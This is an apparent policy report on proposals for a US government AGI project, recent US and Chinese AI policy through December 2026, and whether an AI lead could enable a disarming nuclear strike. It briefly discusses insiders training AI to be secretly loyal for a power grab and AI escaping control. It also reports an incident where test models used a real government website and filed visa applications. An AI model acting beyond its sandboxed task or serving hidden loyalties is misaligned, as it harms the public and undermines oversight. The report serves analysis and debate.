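Much of the case that there should not be a government AI project starts with the Manhattan Project comparison. Gibbons criticises the analogy but accepts part of it. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. Like Aschenbrenner, though, she points out that a president faces checks, such as impeachment, that AI executives do not. Aschenbrenner's remedy is a government project, while Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that apply to every developer.

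Gibbons finds a larger gap in what the Pentagon calls "surety", the practice of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments can do this because they guard their weapons and almost never use them, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. A project that put frontier models under nuclear-style custody would have to withdraw them from most customers. Its supporters could answer that the state need only lock away the most dangerous models and could release weaker ones, as Aschenbrenner expects a civilian industry to follow the project. Gibbons agrees that models as dangerous as some experts claim would deserve nuclear-style surety, but questions whether it is possible now that they have spread so far.

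The Manhattan Project was also a race against a rival that turned out to be far behind. Joe Cirincione recounts in *History of the Nuclear World, Part I* that Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued and tested its first bomb two months later. A crash AI programme could likewise rest on a mistaken view of the enemy and continue after its original purpose has gone. Einstein's regret relies on hindsight, though. In 1939 the scientists had good reason to worry, because Germany had taken over the Czechoslovak uranium mines and stopped selling the ore.

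Other writers think the comparison still holds in important ways. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why scientists kept working on a weapon they knew was so dangerous. He heard similar arguments from AI developers and concluded that people will almost certainly build superintelligence if they can. His conclusion is not a reason to expect that the government will be the one to build it. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws the milder conclusion that the Manhattan Project succeeded through talent and steady research funding. A government can provide both without taking over a company.

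### How a policy becomes an emergency

Aschenbrenner presents his project as a forecast. Some critics answer that such a forecast, addressed to officials, helps bring about the future it describes. They draw on securitisation theory, which international relations scholars use to explain how political questions become security questions. According to the theory, a person with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a state or a people, and if the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject. Physical danger alone doesn't determine how a government responds. For example, a government will probably protest if smoke from a power station across the border kills ten of its people a year, but it may bomb the launch site if a missile kills five.

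With AI, the worry is that Americans would stop weighing a project's drawbacks once they thought national survival depended on it. They could no longer easily debate a pause or an agreement with China, because either would look like surrender. Officials might race even if China weren't, and might be unable to slow down later. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten dangers that people had presented as threats to all humanity, including atomic weapons, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. He found that where governments failed to deal with these dangers, the great powers had generally put national security ahead of the common danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security-studies centre at Stanford, likewise warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

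These critics are right that a prediction can influence the people who hear it, and Aschenbrenner plainly hoped to influence them. But describing how people come to see a threat doesn't show that the threat is false. A Chinese lead in AI might be dangerous whatever Americans called it. Cause and effect are also unclear in Sears's cases. Governments may adopt the language of national survival because their rivalry is already too bitter for cooperation.

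### Power in fewer hands

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that too few people would control too much. When several companies compete, each has engineers who could recognise misconduct at another and a motive to expose it. Competition also makes companies sell their best systems, whereas a sole project could keep its best for itself. The president could also work much more closely with one project than with five. At worst, a few insiders could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them and then use it to seize permanent power. Forethought thinks outsiders would be less likely to discover this loyalty if no other laboratory had the same expertise.

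Supporters of a project can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that a company's chief executive might seize power too. Congress could also write safeguards into the project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, barring it from lobbying, or limiting its work to training and safety testing. Forethought doubts that such safeguards would last, because a government can repeal its own rules, whereas companies must compete to survive. Having several companies would not guarantee a balance of power either, because one might pull far ahead once AI began to improve itself. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to systems close to its best, or to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

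A secret project would also lose outside critics. Gibbons notes that AI company employees have asked for regulation and resigned publicly to warn of the dangers. In a classified programme, they could go to prison for explaining why they resigned. Wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' objections to military use of their work, according to an opinion article from Common Dreams. Supporters of a project can fairly say that companies keep secrets too, and that members of Congress with security clearances might learn more than the public does now. But those members would still need independent experts to interpret the evidence.

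The government might also struggle to keep the best people. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the atomic bomb project and AI development "polar opposites", stressing that the government started the bomb project and understood the science behind it. A government AI project would depend on researchers who had chosen to work for private companies, often for shares in them. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive. However, pooling all the companies' chips could speed up its work. Some people who fear AI would welcome a slower project.

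### A stronger race with China

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the view that a state should hurry to build AGI before its rivals do. Those who favour racing usually think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before it gained that lead.

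Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit. They list five catastrophic risks, and making AI follow its developers' intentions would address only one of them, that AI escapes human control. The people in charge of the AI might still misuse it, a frightened rival might start a war to stop it, rapid change might overwhelm society, or competition might lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time to negotiate. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so delay would hold up safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study each generation of AI before the next arrives.

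In their payoff table, a state scores 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. To allow for the added danger, they cut the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, but 1 is still more than 0, so the danger alone doesn't make restraint the better choice. Restraint becomes better only if a state's own decision affects what its rival does. They argue that it would, and the disagreement is over this point.

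Suppose China would race with probability p if the United States races, and with probability q if it holds back. The United States can expect a score of 4 − 3p from racing and 3 − 3q from restraint, so restraint is better when p − q is greater than one-third. If China's chance of racing is 90 per cent when the United States races and 50 per cent when it holds back, racing scores 1.3 and restraint 1.5. If China's chance of racing is 90 per cent either way, racing still scores 1.3 but restraint scores only 0.3. The paper's numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold of one-third has no special significance. If a mutual race were worse than losing, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

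These objections apply directly to the congressional commission's proposal, which was for a project designed to race. They don't rule out a project designed to go slowly. Forethought points out that pooling American chips could give the United States a larger lead, and that it could give up some of that lead to be more cautious. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Or China might not have enough chips to respond effectively, in which case the American lead would grow. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

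Forethought's best guess, held very tentatively, is that merging Western AGI development into a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10 per cent, and someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably prefer a single project. It also expects that how well a project is run will matter more than how many projects there are. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a joint project between governments, which might ease the rivalry that a purely American project would intensify, but would require states to trust one another with a technology they fear.

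## What governments have done so far

Events up to early December 2026 provide a first test of the forecasts by Aschenbrenner and by Cheng and Katzke. By then the US government had signed contracts with AI companies, blacklisted one, collected voluntary promises from six and set up a task force. It had not merged the laboratories or taken any over. China's government has more control over its companies, but the public evidence doesn't show a unified AGI programme there either.

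### The Genesis Mission and the June directives

The Genesis Mission sounds more like Aschenbrenner's forecast than any other American measure does. President Trump created this AI-for-science programme by executive order in November 2025, and in the order he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. TRT World reported that he put the Department of Energy in charge of building a single platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, AI agents and the government's scientific data. The department had 90 days to list the computing resources it could use and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models.

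Genesis resembles the bomb project mostly in its language. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* points out that the order named no budget or source of funds and set deadlines without measurable scientific targets. The government already owns most of the national laboratories, so part of Genesis is publicly owned. But its stated purpose is to apply AI to medicine, energy and materials science, and the companies that build frontier models keep their own laboratories and customers. Genesis would become a national-security project if it were given a large budget and orders to train frontier models for defence.

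Trump gave Genesis a military role in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the energy secretary to use Genesis to develop AI for national-security missions, including through partnerships with companies. The rest of the memorandum mostly sets the terms on which the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy AI. They must get the most advanced models from several vendors and make sure no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

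These are the terms a demanding customer would set, so they belong under procurement. Some other provisions resemble parts of Aschenbrenner's project. The memorandum calls for high-security computing facilities, a reserve of outside AI experts, and government help with vetting companies' staff and guarding their data centres. But the security help is for "willing" companies, and the facilities depend on money from Congress. The memorandum also required a classified annex within 90 days, so the public cannot rule out stronger instructions.

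An executive order of 2 June came closer to regulation but stopped just short of mandatory testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model before other trusted partners received it, and that the signed order cut this to 30. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

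### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute that followed is the best test so far of what the US government does when a laboratory refuses its demands. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified military systems. The armed forces had reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

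The Pentagon threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions or to label the company a supply-chain risk. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude was too risky for it to use. In March the government chose the label, which let it stop defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their military work.

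The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

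The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could cover almost any AI developer, because they all train their models, restrict some uses and issue updates. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

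Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He noted that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are only weak support for a prediction.

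The government responded to Anthropic's defiance by excluding the company. The designation that remains in force applies to defence work, and other federal agencies may still use Claude. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but its November share sale went ahead. This is evidence against the view that officials who consider AI vital to defence will take over the companies that make it.

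In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A government with eight other suppliers has little reason to seize one company, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the Pentagon had had no alternative. If a single company were a year ahead of the rest and refused to sell, officials would be under much more pressure to compel it. The dispute also supports one of Aschenbrenner's premises, that the national security state will not let a private executive decide how the armed forces use AI.

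### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president place priority orders with companies, and managers who wilfully refuse one risk fines or prison. The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, and can offer loans, grants or guaranteed purchases to expand production. The act also lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report on the training of their largest models, but Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

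A lesser-known provision lets competing firms make voluntary agreements for national defence, with government approval, and gives them some protection from antitrust law. The laboratories could use it to pool work in a joint venture, but it would not force an unwilling company to join.

The act would be most useful for getting more of something a company already sells. If Anthropic's data centres were full, for example, a priority order could move the Pentagon ahead of banks and software firms in the queue for its standard model. But the Pentagon wanted a version without certain restrictions, and under the rules for priority orders, a company can refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that unrestricted Claude was a different product and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government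 could have answered that removing a restriction is a small change to an existing product and that the act itself is broader than these rules. The Pentagon didn't carry out its threat, so no court had to decide.

The act also does not let the president take ownership of a company, since the power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. It offers little support for Ackerman's plan to set prices just short of confiscation, because it does not allow price controls unless Congress approves them separately. A president could use it to direct a large share of a laboratory's computing power towards defence, and if the share were large enough, that would amount to a national-security project. He would almost certainly need a new law to merge the laboratories against their owners' wishes or move their researchers to a secure site.

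### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. They promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and set up board committees to read the audit findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open the option of turning these steps into law later.

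The accord is lighter than any option on the scale of regulation, because no official examiner has to approve anything. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. It became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies and agreed on dates. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

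Congress could make these voluntary audits compulsory and leave the companies in charge of their products. A later administration could instead use what the auditors learn to decide which laboratories to bring under its control. Because the audits could lead to either outcome, the accord is weak evidence for either forecast.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after ordering officials to call AI "super intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was previously a Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and the outside participants include the investor David Sacks and the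 former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, according to Hindustan Times. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force is a committee that coordinates agencies and writes recommendations. The intelligence chief leads it and the defence secretary is a member, so it could grow into a security project, but Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) recalls that Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, the branch of the armed services he founded in his first term, but the Space Force has its own budget, personnel and equipment. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", though so far he has left it to the companies to be first.

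The charter gives the group 120 days to report on AI's risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The group is also to consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the 120 days began on 15 October, when the members adopted the charter at their first official meeting. The report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. The White House account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

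By then the task force had dealt with its first incident. Anthropic itself had disclosed that a model it was testing failed to load a practice copy of a government form, then found the real one on the State Department's website. Its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force then told all AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

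Under the charter, a legal duty to report is still something to study, although the demand sounded compulsory. Michael is designing the reporting system. On 16 October three agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary advice on handling incidents during AI training. Clayton was describing regulation rather than a national-security project when he told the broadcaster Lara Trump that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, 2026).

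The midterm elections of 3 November did not visibly change this course. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force two days later, but it had written the founding memorandum on 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that coordinates prosecutions, guards American AI against foreign misuse and advises on legislation "without burdensome regulation". The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed national incident-reporting standards and how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The newly elected Congress does not sit until January 2027, so it is too early to judge the election's effect on legislation.

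Some members of Congress share Aschenbrenner's concern about theft. An amendment proposed in June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee, would have the Pentagon's AI office prepare strategies to protect model weights and key technical insights from hostile states. It would also create a team to track China's progress towards AGI. Neither this amendment nor the White House's measures would nationalise a laboratory or restore the power to requisition one. Democrats have also pressed for firmer rules. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, which legislation could provide without a state project.

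### Espionage against the laboratories

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a 35-year-old Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The case bears on the espionage trigger in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Prosecutors allege that the device was plugged into a USB port behind a television and concealed in toilet paper, and that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. According to Asianet Newsable, Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to take America's lead, but he did not say that a state was behind it, and the man's nationality doesn't show that one was.

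If the charge is true, the case exposes a different weakness from the one that most worries Aschenbrenner. A microphone can't copy model weights, but it might pick up a description of a new training method, or only business plans that would interest a competitor or a share trader. Protecting a conference room also doesn't require a government takeover. The company can search its rooms and vet its staff, and the FBI can arrest suspects, as it did here.

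The evidence of theft on behalf of China is firmer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to help companies resist "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, so guarding the data centre would not prevent it while the company sells the model to the public.

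The US government has treated these cases as crimes or security problems, which is modest evidence against the claim that espionage will force a government takeover. But no public case yet involves a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading American model, and a theft on that scale might provoke a different response.

### China's hold on its AI companies

China's leaders have more legal power to start a national AI project than an American president, and Xi Jinping would not have to persuade a legislature or wait for an appeals court. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government tries to move technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a commission to direct it. A 2010 law allows the state to requisition civilian property for defence in an emergency, and a 2017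 law obliges companies and citizens to support intelligence work.

The policy directs the armed forces to use what civilian companies and universities produce, much as NSPM-11 directs American agencies to adopt commercial models. It doesn't show that the state runs AI development, though. The main difference is that American companies can refuse more easily. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court twice and won once. A Chinese company that publicly rejected a military request would have no comparable protection, so even an ordinary purchase in China carries some threat of compulsion.

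The Chinese state also exerts influence through investment. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and in early 2025 it created a separate fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI. State investors also hold 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary, which came with a board seat. Such a small stake would give an ordinary investor little influence, so its value to the government comes from the seat and the party's authority behind it. Share ownership is therefore an even poorer guide to state control in China than in the United States.

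In China, AI funding and development are spread across many companies. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, competes with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and several start-ups for customers, researchers and scarce chips. Many of these companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A government that wanted a single secret project would probably stop them from publishing the weights. The national "AI Plus" plan of 2025 sets targets for how widely industry and public services use AI, but no target date for AGI. DeepSeek's founder talks about building AGI, but the heads of American laboratories also did so long before the Pentagon took much interest in them.

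Some evidence suggests that the Chinese state is directing AI development more tightly. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Later that year, details emerged of a secretive state-backed effort in Shenzhen, reportedly coordinated by Huawei, to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. People involved compared it to the Manhattan Project. If the accounts are right, China can organise a secret crash programme when a single missing technology holds it back. But this programme is for chip-making equipment, which is an input to AI, and the companies that would use the chips still compete with one another.

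A merged Chinese AGI programme on the scale Aschenbrenner imagines would be hard to hide completely, because it would take chips away from commercial companies and well-known researchers would stop publishing. No such pattern is publicly apparent, which is fairly good evidence against a merger of the leading laboratories but weak evidence against a smaller military programme, which might use a few thousand chips and researchers unknown abroad. The House amendment proposed a team to watch for Chinese AGI, which suggests that its sponsor, at least, thought the Pentagon wasn't watching closely enough.

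### How the record bears on the two forecasts

The two forecasts include many of the same early events. In the table, "takeover" means the merged project that Aschenbrenner predicts, and "gradual control" means the accumulation of policy tools that Cheng and Katzke predict.

| Development | Place on the scale | Which forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Public research programme, partly state-owned | Both; a large defence budget for training frontier models would favour takeover |
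| June orders on military AI and model testing | Procurement and voluntary testing | Gradual control |
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Procurement, after a threat of compelled production | Gradual control, though officials' refusal to accept a company's veto fits both |
| White House Accord | Self-regulation, below mandatory testing | Both, weakly |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and advice | Both until it reports |
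| Espionage cases | Criminal law and voluntary security help | Gradual control, modestly |
| China's fusion policy and state funds | Procurement and subsidy, with compulsion available | Both; competition among the laboratories counts against takeover |

Most of the American measures also fit a third possibility, in which the government never gains much control. Officials shortened the testing period in the June order, relied on promises in September and discussed no new rules in October. Cheng and Katzke's forecast depends on the government's tools for control continuing to get stronger. The clearest example of this so far is the Pentagon's treatment of its own suppliers.

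The absence of a merged project by December 2026 is, by itself, only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction of one. Suppose a reader gives the project a 50 per cent chance of happening and thinks that, if it happens, it is equally likely to start in any month from October 2026 to December 2028. Only two of those 27 months had passed by the start of December, so even if he is right, there was a 25 in 27 chance of seeing no project yet. The reader would therefore lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 48, and to about 31 if there is still no project at the end of 2027.

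The lack of preparation for a project is better evidence about whether one will start soon than the fact that none exists yet. Before researchers could move to a secure site in 2027, Congress would have to provide money, officials would have to choose or build the site, and the companies would have to negotiate terms with their shareholders. A classified programme could hide some of this, but spending in the trillions would be hard to hide, and Anthropic, as a listed company, would have to tell investors about a merger.

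## The case that a large AI lead could end nuclear retaliation

Aschenbrenner expects a government project largely because he thinks superintelligence would decide wars, even against a nuclear-armed enemy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a state with a lead of a couple of years could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion from more modest assumptions about AI. He builds on a 2017 argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that ordinary improvements in computing were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

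### Decades of military research in a few years

Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its guided bombs, stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights gave it a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, and 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

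If AI speeds up military progress by a factor of k, a lead of L years in AI is worth about k × L years of ordinary progress. Fitting a century of progress into a decade makes k equal to ten, so a lead of two or three years in AI would be worth 20 to 30 years, about the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which would be worth only about six years even if k were ten. If slow testing and construction held k down to three, a two-year lead would also be worth six. Aschenbrenner responds that AI may start improving itself so fast that only a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction, such as the time needed to field new weapons, would slow progress.

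The Gulf War is also a poor guide to fighting a nuclear-armed state. The coalition won overwhelmingly, destroying about a hundred tanks for each one it lost, but an attacker that destroyed 99 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would still leave about 18. The task in that war most like a disarming strike was finding Iraq's mobile missiles, and the coalition had enormous difficulty with it, as Lieber and Press recall in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their work for policymakers.

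Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would solve this problem too. Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would slip in and sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also allows for inventions nobody can yet foresee, which might include a way to deactivate warheads from a distance. Nobody can assess that last possibility, but the others are engineering projects, and Pimpale tries to work out what they would require.

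### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral revulsion that has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons. His central claim is that these tasks are physically possible and have been out of reach mainly because they cost too much. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and production engineering, and make military hardware about ten times cheaper for whichever country has the better AI.

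He assumes AI systems that can do nearly all routine office work and most programming, while people run the experiments. His argument doesn't require superintelligence or better robots. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt the project. The table combines his two essays.

| Requirement | Main obstacle now | What AI-assisted engineering might add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Satellites and radars detect an attack before it lands | Better cyberattacks; fast-arriving missiles already exist |
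| Destroy submarines | They hide in a very large ocean | Cheaper satellites and better underwater drones |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They disperse when their owner is on alert | Faster image analysis; the basic satellites need no AI breakthrough |
| Destroy silos | Only a very close hit will do | More accurate guidance |
| Intercept surviving missiles | The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success | Interceptors cheap enough to build in very large numbers |
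| Overcome the taboo | A strike would kill millions of civilians | Accurate, low-yield warheads |

The first and third of these depend least on AI. Pimpale thinks states could already build satellites that track mobile launchers, and he considers this the part most likely to work. Interception gains most from cheap engineering, and it also makes the other parts easier, because an attacker that can stop 30 warheads in flight doesn't need to destroy those 30 before launch. But he estimates that a missile submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, so one missed submarine could launch 80 to 160 warheads. He expects a good future defence to stop a few dozen.

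The easiest version of Pimpale's plan is a surprise attack in peacetime. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea and hit everything else quickly. But a country can't hide tens of thousands of interceptors. A rival that saw them being deployed would have good reason to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea, and the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise. Pimpale recognises that missile defence suits an open build-up better than a secret one, but he expects the leader's faster engineering to make up for the warning that an open build-up gives.

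### What a cheap interceptor would change

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a state can build another nuclear missile for $1 million, and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If the first state adds 100 missiles for $100 million, the rival must spend $1 billion to stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, the rival can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million, and building more missiles becomes a losing strategy.

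The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. If stopping a missile takes n interceptors at $100,000 each, defense is cheaper than the missile only when n is less than ten. Suppose a missile releases eight warheads before it is hit, and the rival fires two interceptors at each warhead. The rival needs 16 interceptors, which cost $1.6 million, so defense is again more expensive than the $1 million missile. This is one reason Pimpale wants interceptors in orbit, where they might hit a missile before it releases its warheads.

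A much richer country could still compete if its interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. The United States could in principle outspend Russia ten to one, though other demands on its budget would make that very hard. Cheap interceptors would matter more against China, which could afford to keep building missiles.

Pimpale chose these prices to illustrate the idea. In the longer essay, he estimates that AI could cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to about $3 million. That is three times the price of his hypothetical missile, but real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, and he expects each interceptor to carry tens of small "kill vehicles" that steer themselves into separate targets. With 20 on board, the cost per kill vehicle would be $150,000. So his plan could work if the kill vehicles worked and AI cut the interceptor's price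 by a factor of 23.

### How much of the cost is intellectual labour

To support the claim that AI could cut costs about tenfold, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. By his figures, they spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and 21 to 22 per cent on administration, which includes finance, legal work and business development. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing what they sell. This covers materials, bought-in components, and technicians' welding and assembly, as well as engineers' work on manufacturing, testing and quality.

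If AI did everything in the first two categories for free, the companies would still pay 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, so their products would cost about a third to a half as much. If AI removes a share a of the cost, the total falls by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so a tenfold cut requires a to be 0.9. Intellectual labour is probably between half and three-quarters of these companies' spending, counting the engineers in production but not the propellant, hardware and test facilities in the research budget. That would limit the cut to between twofold and fourfold. A threefold cut would bring the interceptor in his example down from $10 million to about $3.3 million, which is still more than three times the price of a $1 million missile.

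Pimpale replies that the price of the components a company buys also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, a device that measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, though the camera sensor, housing and processor inside it may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and for testing the device for use in space, and the maker sells too few to spread these costs widely. If AI cut the supplier's costs as well as the rocket company's, the savings would add up along the supply chain.

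But the star tracker also shows how much a buyer can save without AI. Spreading a $10 million development cost over 100 units adds $100,000 to each, while spreading it over 10,000 adds only $1,000. A rival that is good at mass production, such as China, could get the same saving by placing a large order, so the saving would not give the AI leader an advantage.

The two companies may also be misleading examples. Both are young and still developing new rockets, so research takes up an unusually large part of their spending. A state that built 100,000 interceptors would spread the design costs across all of them and spend most of its money on materials, manufacture and launches. AI could therefore remove a smaller share of the cost at the scale Pimpale's plan requires. He concedes that mass production depends on practical know-how that AI may not be able to supply, and that even with unlimited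 intelligence, progress would have to wait for people to finish experiments.

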